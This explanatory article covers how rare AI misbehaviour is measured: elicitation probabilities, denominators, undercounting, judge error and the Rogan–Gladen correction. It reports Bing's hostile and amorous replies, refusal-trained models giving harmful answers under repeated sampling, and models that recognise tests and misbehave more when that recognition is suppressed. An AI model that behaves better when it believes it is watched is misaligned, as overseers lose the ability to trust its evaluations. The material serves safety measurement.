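# Measuring How Common Rare AI Behaviours Are When They Appear Only Under Adversarial Questioning

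## The behaviours and the rates used to count them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce replies that their developers did not intend and that ordinary users almost never see. A model may turn hostile, encourage a delusion or give dangerous instructions, but only when someone presses it hard. Adversarial probing is questioning meant to bring out behaviour the model does not normally show. It is called sustained questioning when it continues over several turns of one conversation. The rate of such behaviour may be close to zero in everyday use and high under probing, so researchers need to specify which rate they are reporting.

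### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of an OpenAI-based chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days some users were publishing strange replies from it. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, relays one exchange in which the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" after its user turned out to be a journalist. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked with the chatbot for two hours. According to Fortune (2023), its tone moved from cordial to mistrustful and ended in declarations of love.

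Microsoft first explained the trouble on 15 February, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It said the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions and gave two probable causes. A very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model tends to adopt the user's tone. Microsoft added that the second problem "requires a lot of prompting so most of you won't run into it". Two days later, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one user question and Bing's reply. It reported that only about 1% of chat conversations had 50 or more messages. A spokesperson told Comeau (2023), in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*, that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1% had 55 or more.

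Microsoft's warning was about the number of questions in a session, but its statistics counted messages. If it counted messages from both sides, 15 questions come to about 30 messages, and between 1% and 10% of sessions were that long. If it counted only the user's messages, about 10% of sessions were long enough. Either way, no more than roughly one session in ten was long enough for the trouble Microsoft described. The published figures don't show how many of those long sessions contained an odd reply.

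The pattern seen in Bing, an early product, appeared again in ChatGPT. OpenAI later wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

### From a query to a rate

A query is the input to which the model replies, including any earlier turns. The sixteenth question of a Bing session was therefore a different query from the same words typed into a new window, because the model also received the fifteen earlier exchanges. The query distribution is the set of queries that a rate covers, together with how often each occurs. When Microsoft capped Bing sessions at five turns, it removed all long-session queries from the distribution, so the share of conversations with odd replies could fall without any change to the model.

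A model can also give different replies to the same query. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens; at temperature 1, the draw uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same query always gives the same reply.

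Someone then has to decide whether a reply shows the behaviour. This is the job of the judge, which may be a person or another model, and in very simple cases a fixed text pattern can stand in for it. With a judge in place, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the behaviour. In symbols, for a query x,

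p(x) = Pr[B(o) = 1],

where o is a reply drawn at random from the model's replies to x, and B(o) equals 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in o and 0 if not.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that in the long run a model refuses a certain query 999 times in 1,000 and complies once. The elicitation probability is 0.001. A tester who draws one reply will record the query as safe 99.9% of the time, but a user who sends it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of receiving at least one bad reply.

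Elicitation probabilities of this size and much smaller can be measured with enough samples, though at 1 in 100,000 it takes 50 million replies to collect about 500 examples. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million replies from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, to each of 20 short prompts written by real users. They checked every reply for seven behaviours, including profanity and the use of Chinese characters. Of the 140 pairs of prompt and behaviour, 108 produced at least 500 hits, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The behaviours are stand-ins, chosen because a text pattern can detect them, and no reply ran beyond 50 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about serious failures in large models.

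Elicitation probability is defined for a single query, but two other rates are defined for sets of conversations. The rate under probing is the share of probed conversations in which the behaviour appears, and it depends on who does the probing, how skilled they are and how many turns they use. The rate in use, also called prevalence, is the share of all real conversations (or messages, where stated) in which the behaviour appears, and it depends on what users do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one way to estimate prevalence before release, in which the new model writes the next reply to the openings of past conversations and the results are judged.

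The gap between the two rates can be very large, and developers sometimes publish both kinds of figure on the same page. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 91% of an updated GPT-5's replies complied with the company's guidelines in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI picked the test cases because they were likely to bring out bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the result does not mean that 9% of ChatGPT's replies on the subject fall short. The same caution applies when a test finds a single failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is a different task from estimating its probability.

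### The choice of denominator

The rate of a behaviour in actual use can be calculated with different denominators. The table below uses invented figures for one week of a chatbot's traffic. The behaviour appears in 600 replies, spread across 400 conversations with 300 different users. All 400 are among 1,000 conversations, here called determined attempts, in which the user deliberately tried to cause the behaviour.

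| Denominator | Cases with the behaviour | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replies | 600 | 20,000,000 | 0.003% |
| Conversations | 400 | 4,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Users | 300 | 1,000,000 | 0.03% |
| Determined attempts | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |

All four rates are correct and count the same events, but the last is more than 10,000 times the first. The rate per user suits a developer who wants to know how many people encounter the behaviour. Someone worried about misuse will look at the rate per determined attempt, because a person who wants a forbidden answer does not behave like an average user. A percentage is ambiguous when a report leaves out the denominator.

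Real figures also change with the denominator, though less dramatically. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These rates count signals in what users write, not faults in the model's replies. The company's figures on suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, differ in definition as well as denominator, so the ratio between them reflects both differences. The figure for users covers explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts more broadly.

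A figure's denominator can also change when others repeat it. Microsoft had written that about 1% of Bing *conversations* ran to 50 or more messages. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) reported this as about 1% of *users*. The second figure does not follow from the first. If many users each had one very long conversation among dozens of short ones, the share of users would be far above 1%. If a few users had nearly all the long conversations, it would be below 1%.

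### Three measures of risk across many queries

A deployed model receives many queries, each with its own elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which develops Claude, use three measures to summarise the risk across n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. They ultimately aim to forecast these measures for far more queries than anyone can test, but the definitions are useful without the forecasts.

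The worst-query risk is the largest of the n probabilities. It measures how reliably the most effective query in the set brings out the behaviour.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. A query counts only if it routinely produces the behaviour, so one with a probability of 0.001 contributes nothing. Despite its name, the behaviour frequency is not how often the behaviour occurs in use.

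The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers each of the n queries once. The chance that query i produces no bad reply is 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these chances together gives the probability that nothing goes wrong at all, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the aggregate risk:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For 1,000,000 queries with a probability of one in a million each, this is

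1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63,

or about 63%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same numbers to argue that such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average. That is right as an average, since a million times one in a million is 1. Their footnote, however, also treats this average as an approximation to the aggregate risk, which works only when the product of n and p is well below 1. Here it would turn 63% into certainty. About 37% of days would in fact pass without any harmful output, another 37% would have exactly one, and the remaining 26% would have two or more.

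Two invented populations of 1,000,000 queries show how the same aggregate risk can accompany very different results on the other two measures. In the first, every query has an elicitation probability of one in a million. In the second, one query has a probability of 0.63 and the rest have exactly zero. The aggregate risk is 63% in both, but the worst-query risk is 0.000001 in the first and 0.63 in the second, and only the second contains a query above a threshold of 0.5. A developer could remove the risk in the second population by blocking that one query, but the first has no particular query to block. In experiments on dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues found that many queries, each unlikely to draw a bad reply, can together produce a high aggregate risk. A language model wrote the queries for those experiments, so the result shows that risk can build up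 in this way, but not how much of it does so in real traffic.

The fourth quantity, the rate in use per message, is the average of p(x) over the real query distribution. It does not depend on the number of queries, as long as the mix of queries stays the same. But the aggregate risk rises with every additional query for which p(x) is above zero, so a figure for it means little without the number of queries.

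### Rare queries and rare replies

The rate per message is an average over queries, so it can be low because few queries trigger the behaviour, because those that do trigger it rarely, or both. For example, the rate is one in a million if one query in a million triggers the behaviour every time, if every query triggers it in one reply in a million, or if one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the rest never trigger it. These cases give the same expected number of bad replies, so that total is not enough to distinguish them.

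Angell and colleagues argue that most safety tests examine only the first source of rarity, because testers vary the queries but draw only one reply, or a few, to each. To examine the second source, they took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with no disguise or trick added, and put them to five models trained to refuse such requests. With a single greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from the same 1.6% to 63.9%, about ten percentage points below Llama-3.1-8B. For Olmo-3-7B, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

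The higher percentages may be partly due to judging errors. A model judged the replies, and with 10,000 replies per request, even a very good judge has many chances to err. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 (an invented figure), it would record at least one false hit for about 63% of the requests. The percentages also count a request with one hit in 10,000 the same as a request with thousands, so they show how many requests have a non-zero probability of producing the behaviour, but not how large that probability is.

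*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite design to isolate rare queries. It uses greedy decoding throughout, so each prompt either produces the behaviour or does not, and the probability depends only on the choice of prompt. The study generates prompts artificially with the help of a second model and estimates how often replies become excessively long or repetitive. These estimates vary substantially with the prompt distribution, even for the same model and behaviour, so the paper presents them as controlled reference measures for comparing models on a common set of prompts, not as estimates of prevalence in deployment.

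In a long conversation, a rare reply can lead to a rare query, because each reply becomes part of the next query. The model might produce an unusual reply at the fifth turn only once in 1,000 attempts, but the sixth query, which hardly any other user will send, may then be quite likely to draw another odd reply. Microsoft's remark that Bing tended to reflect its user's tone is consistent with this, although the company published nothing that would separate the rarity of the queries from the rarity of the replies. Repeating only the last query of such a conversation measures the elicitation probability for that query, so estimating the chance of reaching it requires starting again from the first turn.

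## Why counts from ordinary use come out too low

Five things have to happen before a rare behaviour enters a count from ordinary use. A user has to probe the model, the probing has to go on long enough, and the model has to show the behaviour. Then a person or software has to detect it, and someone has to record it. Cases drop out at every step. If few users probe the model, the behaviour really is rare in use, but the count is too low if cases occur and nobody records them.

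### Where cases drop out

Most users bring ordinary tasks to a chatbot and never press it, so their conversations reveal little about how it behaves under pressure. Some of those who do press it stop after a turn or two, before later turns could show more of its behaviour. Microsoft saw trouble in long Bing sessions, but no more than about one session in ten reached that length. Even long and hostile questioning can fail to produce the behaviour, because the model can reply differently to the same prompt.

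When the behaviour does appear, the user may not notice it or may not tell anyone. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches the social network X for public reports of AI systems that appear to scheme, which roughly means pursuing hidden aims. It explains that such posts capture only part of what happens, because less technical users may not recognise the behaviour as noteworthy, confidentiality may stop professional developers from sharing transcripts, and many people who see something odd don't post about it. The true rate is therefore almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but outsiders can't tell by how much without AI developers' monitoring data. People who deliberately obtain a forbidden answer also have little reason to report it.

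Each step keeps only a share of the cases that reached it, so the shares multiply:

recorded cases = N × a × b × c × d × e.

N is the number of conversations, and a is the share that contain adversarial probing. b is the share of those in which the probing continues over several turns, and c is the share of these longer conversations in which the behaviour appears. Someone detects a share d of the true cases and records a share e of the detected ones. If the behaviour appears only under sustained questioning, a × b × c is the share of all conversations in which it appears, and d × e is the share of true cases that someone records.

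### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A chatbot handles 10 million conversations, and the behaviour appears only under sustained questioning. The last two rows of the table are alternative ways of recording the same 600 cases.

| Stage | Share kept | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | – | 10,000,000 |
| A user probes the model | 1% | 100,000 |
| The probing continues over several turns | 20% | 20,000 |
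| The behaviour appears | 3% | 600 |
| An automatic detector records the case | 50% of the 600 | 300 |
| The user reports the case | 1% of the 600 | 6 |

Sustained questioning occurs in 0.2% of conversations, and the true rate in use is 600 in 10 million, or 6 per 100,000. The detector gives 3 per 100,000. A company that relied on user reports would get 0.06 per 100,000, which is a hundredth of the true rate and a fiftieth of the detector's figure. Neither count includes any false cases.

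The company could instead have people read a random sample of 10,000 conversations. On average such a sample contains 0.6 cases, and the chance that it contains none is

(1 − 0.00006)^10,000 ≈ 0.55,

or about 55%. There is a 33% chance of exactly one case, which would suggest a rate of 10 per 100,000, and a 12% chance of two or more, which would suggest at least 20 per 100,000. The method is not biased, because the average over many such samples would be 6 per 100,000. But the most likely result of a single sample is zero, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the behaviour never occurs. If the company used its detector instead of careful readers, the chance of finding nothing would rise to about 74%.

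### Undercounts and correct low averages

Suppose the company improves its detector until it catches all 600 cases. It then correctly measures the rate in ordinary use as 6 per 100,000 conversations. Under sustained questioning, the behaviour still appears in 3% of conversations, a rate 500 times as high. Better counting can't close that gap, because the first rate is a share of all conversations in ordinary use and the second is a share of only those with sustained questioning.

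If the company knows that its detector catches half of all cases, it can correct an undercount by dividing the 300 recorded cases by 0.5 to get 600. A low average that is already correct needs no such adjustment, but it holds only while users keep their habits. If a new trick spreads online and sustained questioning rises from 0.2% to 1% of conversations, true cases rise from 600 to 3,000 with no change to the model. A better detector can also raise the recorded count when the behaviour is no more common. If it catches 80% of cases instead of 50%, the company records 480 cases instead of 300. The company therefore can't tell from the recorded count alone whether the model, its users or the detector changed.

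### One reply per query

Traffic logs usually contain one reply to each query, and many safety tests also draw only one, which can miss many harmful replies. In a repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 1.6% of requests with a single greedy reply per request, and to 74.0% with 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model. A judge model scored each reply on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

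The extra replies also changed the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 replies per request. (The paper's text calls the model Llama-3.2-8B at this point, apparently by mistake.) A ranking of the four models based on one greedy reply per request would depend on very few answers. Out of 313 requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to five (1.6%), Phi-4 to three (1.0%) and Olmo-3-7B to one (0.3%).

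If a tester samples one reply at temperature 1 to each of many queries, the share of hits is an unbiased estimate of the average elicitation probability, because each query produces a hit with its own elicitation probability. This isn't true of greedy decoding, where a query with an elicitation probability of 0.001 will usually get the same harmless reply every time, so the total leaves out its small risk. Even with random sampling, one reply per query can't show which queries carry the risk.

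A fixed list of test questions can also miss risks that depend on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 plain, non-adversarial ways each, and found that a rewording could change the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The second figure is the highest of 25 estimates, so a typical change is smaller. The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering, so they provide no figures for sustained questioning.

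Many tests are also small. Jones and colleagues give the example of a trick that fails in thousands of test attempts but works once in a million attempts after release. At that rate, a test with 5,000 attempts (an invented figure) would have a 99.5% chance of recording no successes.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers can probe the model themselves instead of waiting for users to do it. But a model that can tell it is being tested, an ability called test recognition or evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would with a real user. The measured rate under probing would then be too low, and so would any rate in use calculated from it. In the worked example, if the behaviour appeared in 1% of test conversations instead of 3%, the company would expect 200 cases after release and get 600. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists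 test recognition among the main weaknesses of traditional tests. In some of those tests, GPT-5.2 classified almost all the material as test material.

A model may recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. Researchers check whether it does by steering, which means altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They find a pattern of activations associated with tests and suppress it while the model writes its reply. If misbehaviour then increases, the original test may have underestimated how often the model misbehaves.

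Anthropic ran this experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the summary in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), the steered model was in some cases more likely to take misaligned actions in honeypot scenarios, which are staged to give a model an opportunity to misbehave. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one of the patterns involved, linked to fake or suspicious content. When Anthropic suppressed this pattern, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more.

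Later Claude models gave mixed results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's recognition of being tested led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", chiefly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that real users may get more help with misuse than the tests showed, or that the model may treat signs of a staged request as signs of misuse. In the second case, its suspicion would also protect against real misuse, and the original test was not too favourable. Mowshowitz remarks that it shouldn't be very hard to find out which explanation is right. He also notes that steering reduced the model's statements about being tested more than its unstated recognition, so the experiment may have removed only part of the effect.

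The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes a claim that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in recent earlier models. The claim is second-hand and comes from another Claude model's review of Anthropic's draft. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of test recognition with "only modest behavioral effects".

Evidence from other developers' models is also mixed. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that newer open models more often write that they are being tested, and that this inflates measured safety. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no such inflation in either model it steered. One of them, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, had a self-preservation score of 33.2% without steering. Steering it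 in opposite directions, one meant to suppress test recognition and the other to strengthen it, lowered the score to 22.4% and 27.0%. Since both lowered the score, the steering itself may have disturbed the answers. A rise in misbehaviour could have the same cause, so these experiments need a control, such as equally strong steering in a random direction.

Some researchers avoid the problem by telling the model about the test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), an explicit statement that the test was about alignment changed how models judged military actions. For nine models, the number of civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. The models changed their answers without needing a hidden aim or elaborate reasoning about their training. But real tests seldom include such a statement, so the result doesn't show how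 strongly a model reacts to a test it has to recognise for itself.

Testers can't solve the problem by looking for replies in which the model mentions a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. In each, an internal pattern separated real users' prompts from test prompts with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two sets of prompts also differ in subject and style, which may explain part of the separation. Each model then answered 1,000 test prompts three times, and a judge found no sign of test recognition in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The internal pattern also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 for every model. A reply that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model took the prompt for real use.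 By contrast, Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Labelling a test as real use doesn't reliably help either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built for research that tends to produce a particular marker when the prompt looks like a test. The marker almost disappeared when a line stated that the scenario was not an evaluation, but a line stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model.

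### Incidents that never reach a public record

Outsiders usually have no access to a developer's logs, so many rely on public collections of AI incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how cases reach such a collection as a funnel with six filters. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI as the cause, and someone has to make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half the cases that reached each filter passed it (an invented figure), fewer than 2% would pass all six.

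Reported incidents are not typical. The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections, depends mainly on news articles that volunteers submit. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, almost all of them from reports in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, found that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that this way of collecting incidents favours sudden and alarming events. Growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that anyone can report. Failures under sustained questioning may be similarly easy to miss, because a model's behaviour can drift over many turns without any one reply standing out.

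Reporting laws do little to fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish them. The laws in California and, from 2027, New York apply to a handful of leading developers and to extreme events such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

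A case study by Mengesha and colleagues illustrates how little the databases contain. They asked how many US conversations each year involve a chatbot that encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, when a user seeks support. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, six of which described individual people, whereas Mengesha and colleagues estimated about 4 million conversations. They extended OpenAI's figure for weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning to all US chatbot users, which gave about 12 million relevant conversations. They then multiplied this by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests.

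The estimate of 4 million is probably much too high, because OpenAI chose those test conversations for their difficulty. If bad replies were a tenth as common in real conversations, the estimate would fall to 400,000, far outside the factor of two that Mengesha and colleagues allowed for error. The database also collects events that made the news, while the estimate counts conversations whether or not anyone came to harm. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't give a reporting rate, but the difference is large enough to show that the database count can't be used as a measure of the number of bad replies.

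### Drug reactions as a measured parallel

Researchers have directly measured how often side effects of medicines go unreported. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to a national scheme, much as users can report a chatbot's behaviour. Researchers can monitor a group of patients closely, count their reactions and check how many were reported to the scheme.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions never reached the scheme, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%. At 82%, the true number is about six times the reported number, and at 98% it is 50 times. Among 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening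 skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national programme. But staff at one Australian hospital had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs.

Reporting varies too much for a single correction factor to work. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared UK hospital statistics with reports to the national scheme for 20 types of reaction. Depending on the type, the number of reports ranged from 0 to 130% of the number of hospital cases. Where it exceeded 100%, the scheme held more cases than the hospital statistics, so either the hospital count was incomplete or the two systems classified cases differently.

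Applying the 94% from the studies of medicines to AI incidents would be a mistake. Those studies could compare reports with an independent count, but a similar count for chatbots would require access to private conversations. Chatbot users also have no professional duty to report, and some of them want the behaviour to occur. A company could still use the same method by thoroughly searching a random sample of its conversations, counting the cases and checking how many its users had reported.

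### Errors in the opposite direction

Publicity can make a behaviour look more common than it is. In Mengesha and colleagues' case study, a second collection, run by the OECD, had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The OECD's software groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so later coverage of the same event can be counted as a new incident. The records can also include safety tests. In three of the 12 entries in the AI Incident Database, testers had brought out the bad replies themselves.

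Attention also changes over time. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* notes that media coverage and the newness of a drug can both affect the number of reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, predicts a similar pattern. Public interest in AI increases reporting, and companies that spend more on detection disclose more cases, but individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, under-reporting probably far outweighs the other errors, but it doesn't measure their relative sizes.

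False alarms can greatly inflate the count when true cases are rare. If the detector in the worked example also flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would add about 1,000 false cases to its 300 true ones, and the count would be more than twice the true number.

The largest overestimates come from treating hand-picked hard prompts as a sample of ordinary use. In the worked example, suppose a tester correctly measures a rate of 3% under sustained questioning. If the tester then applied that rate to all 10 million conversations, they would predict 300,000 cases instead of 600.

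## Deciding whether a reply shows the behaviour

Every rate described so far depends on a judge's decisions. When the behaviour is rare, the judge's mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases. Analysts can correct a count for these mistakes, but only if they know quite precisely how often the judge makes them.

### Writing a criterion

A judge needs a written criterion that another judge would apply in the same way. "The reply encourages a delusion" is a poor criterion because careful readers can disagree about what counts as encouragement. A better one might require that the model's last reply presents as true a plainly false belief that the user has expressed. It could exclude fiction the user asked for and sympathy for the user's feelings. Readers can check each of these points against the text.

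A criterion can also specify whether a reply must be accurate to count as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated replies to harmful requests on a five-level scale, from outright refusal (1) to full compliance (5). The paper counted replies at level 3 (partial help with significant caveats) or above as harmful. A reply that went along with the request counted even if its instructions wouldn't work. This rule measures how often a model complies, so it gives a higher rate than a rule that counts only usable instructions.

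The criterion should also state how much of the conversation it covers. OpenAI's graders for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* label only the final reply. A judge that reads the whole conversation can notice a gradual drift, but it may overlook a short passage in a long text. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), LLaMA-3 was asked to find harmful sentences scattered through longer inputs, and it found a larger share when they made up half the input than when they made up 5%. That experiment used separate offensive sentences, so it provides little evidence about slow changes of tone.

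Two people can test a criterion by labelling the same replies separately. Suppose they read 1,000 replies, both flag the same six, and each flags four that the other doesn't. They agree on 99.2% of all replies, but on only six of the 14 that at least one of them flagged. For a rare behaviour the second figure is more informative, because two people who never flagged anything would agree 100% of the time. The eight disputed replies also show where the criterion needs to be clearer.

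### Keywords, scores and model judges

A keyword search works well when the behaviour is the use of particular words, as with the profanity that Xun and colleagues counted. It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text. It works badly when the behaviour depends on meaning. A search for standard refusal phrases would miss a refusal in unusual words, and would wrongly count as a refusal a reply that apologises and then complies.

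Model judges can apply a criterion about meaning to millions of replies. They can answer yes or no, or give a graded score that separates clear cases from borderline ones. But style also affects their judgments. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which adding an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

The choice of model matters too. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest uses models to label posts. They compared several judges with a single trained reviewer, treating experts' rulings as correct. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4.0 percentage points more of the violations than the reviewer but wrongly flagged 3.3 points more of the acceptable posts. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14.0 points fewer of the violations and wrongly flagged 2.7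 points fewer of the acceptable posts. A majority vote of three human reviewers beat the single reviewer on both measures, so one person's label is also an imperfect standard.

### Moving the threshold

Turning graded scores into a rate requires choosing a threshold. The table uses invented figures for 100,000 replies, of which 100 truly show the behaviour. The judge scores each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

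| Threshold | Replies flagged | Measured rate | True cases flagged | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.03% | 27 | 3 |
| 0.75 or more | 100 | 0.10% | 67 | 33 |
| 0.5 or more | 300 | 0.30% | 87 | 213 |
| 0.25 or more | 1,000 | 1.00% | 95 | 905 |

For the same replies, the measured rate is 33 times as high at the loosest threshold as at the strictest. At a threshold of 0.75, it equals the true rate only because the 33 missed cases and the 33 false alarms cancel out. They would not cancel out in traffic with a different share of true cases. A different threshold would also have changed the percentages that Angell and colleagues reported. A developer who compares two periods should therefore fix both the criterion and the threshold in advance.

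### Sensitivity, specificity and rare cases

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of harmless replies that it does not flag, and the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity. At the 0.75 threshold in the table, sensitivity is 67% (67 of 100) and specificity is about 99.97% (99,867 of 99,900).

High specificity isn't enough when the behaviour is very rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity is 99.9%. In 10,000 replies, the judge flags on average

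- 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 true cases, and
- 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10 harmless replies.

Suppose one reply in 10,000 shows the behaviour, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. On average, it will flag about 10.8 of every 10,000 replies. About 7% of those flags will be correct, and the measured rate will be nearly 11 times the true one. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add 0.2 flags, while raising the specificity to 99.99% would remove nine. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their judge's instructions to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity.

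False alarms are also common in published safety tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four open models on 100 harmful requests, using five methods that ranged from plain requests to automated attacks. A widely used judge called StrongREJECT scored the replies. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies it had marked as harmful, and found that 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently by mistake.) Angell and colleagues used the same judge with a similar cut-off, but the 22% can't be used to correct their figures because it depends on the mix of attacks and models in the sample.

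The same researchers tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. But StrongREJECT had wrongly classified every harmless reply in the subset as harmful, so the test was much harder than judging ordinary replies. People also didn't label any of the replies that StrongREJECT had classified as safe, so we can't tell from the labels how many harmful replies it missed.

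### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If analysts know the sensitivity and specificity, they can work back from the measured rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true rate, p the measured rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from true cases and from harmless replies, so

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ).

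Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (Se + Sp − 1)θ + (1 − Sp),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example above, p is 0.00108, so the corrected rate is (0.00108 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0001, the true rate of 1 in 10,000. The formula works only if Se + Sp is greater than 1, which means the judge does better than chance.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to model judges. People label a calibration set, and the analyst uses it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In simulations with 1,000 judged replies, 200 labelled ones, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost always missed it. The lowest nonzero true rate simulated was 5%.

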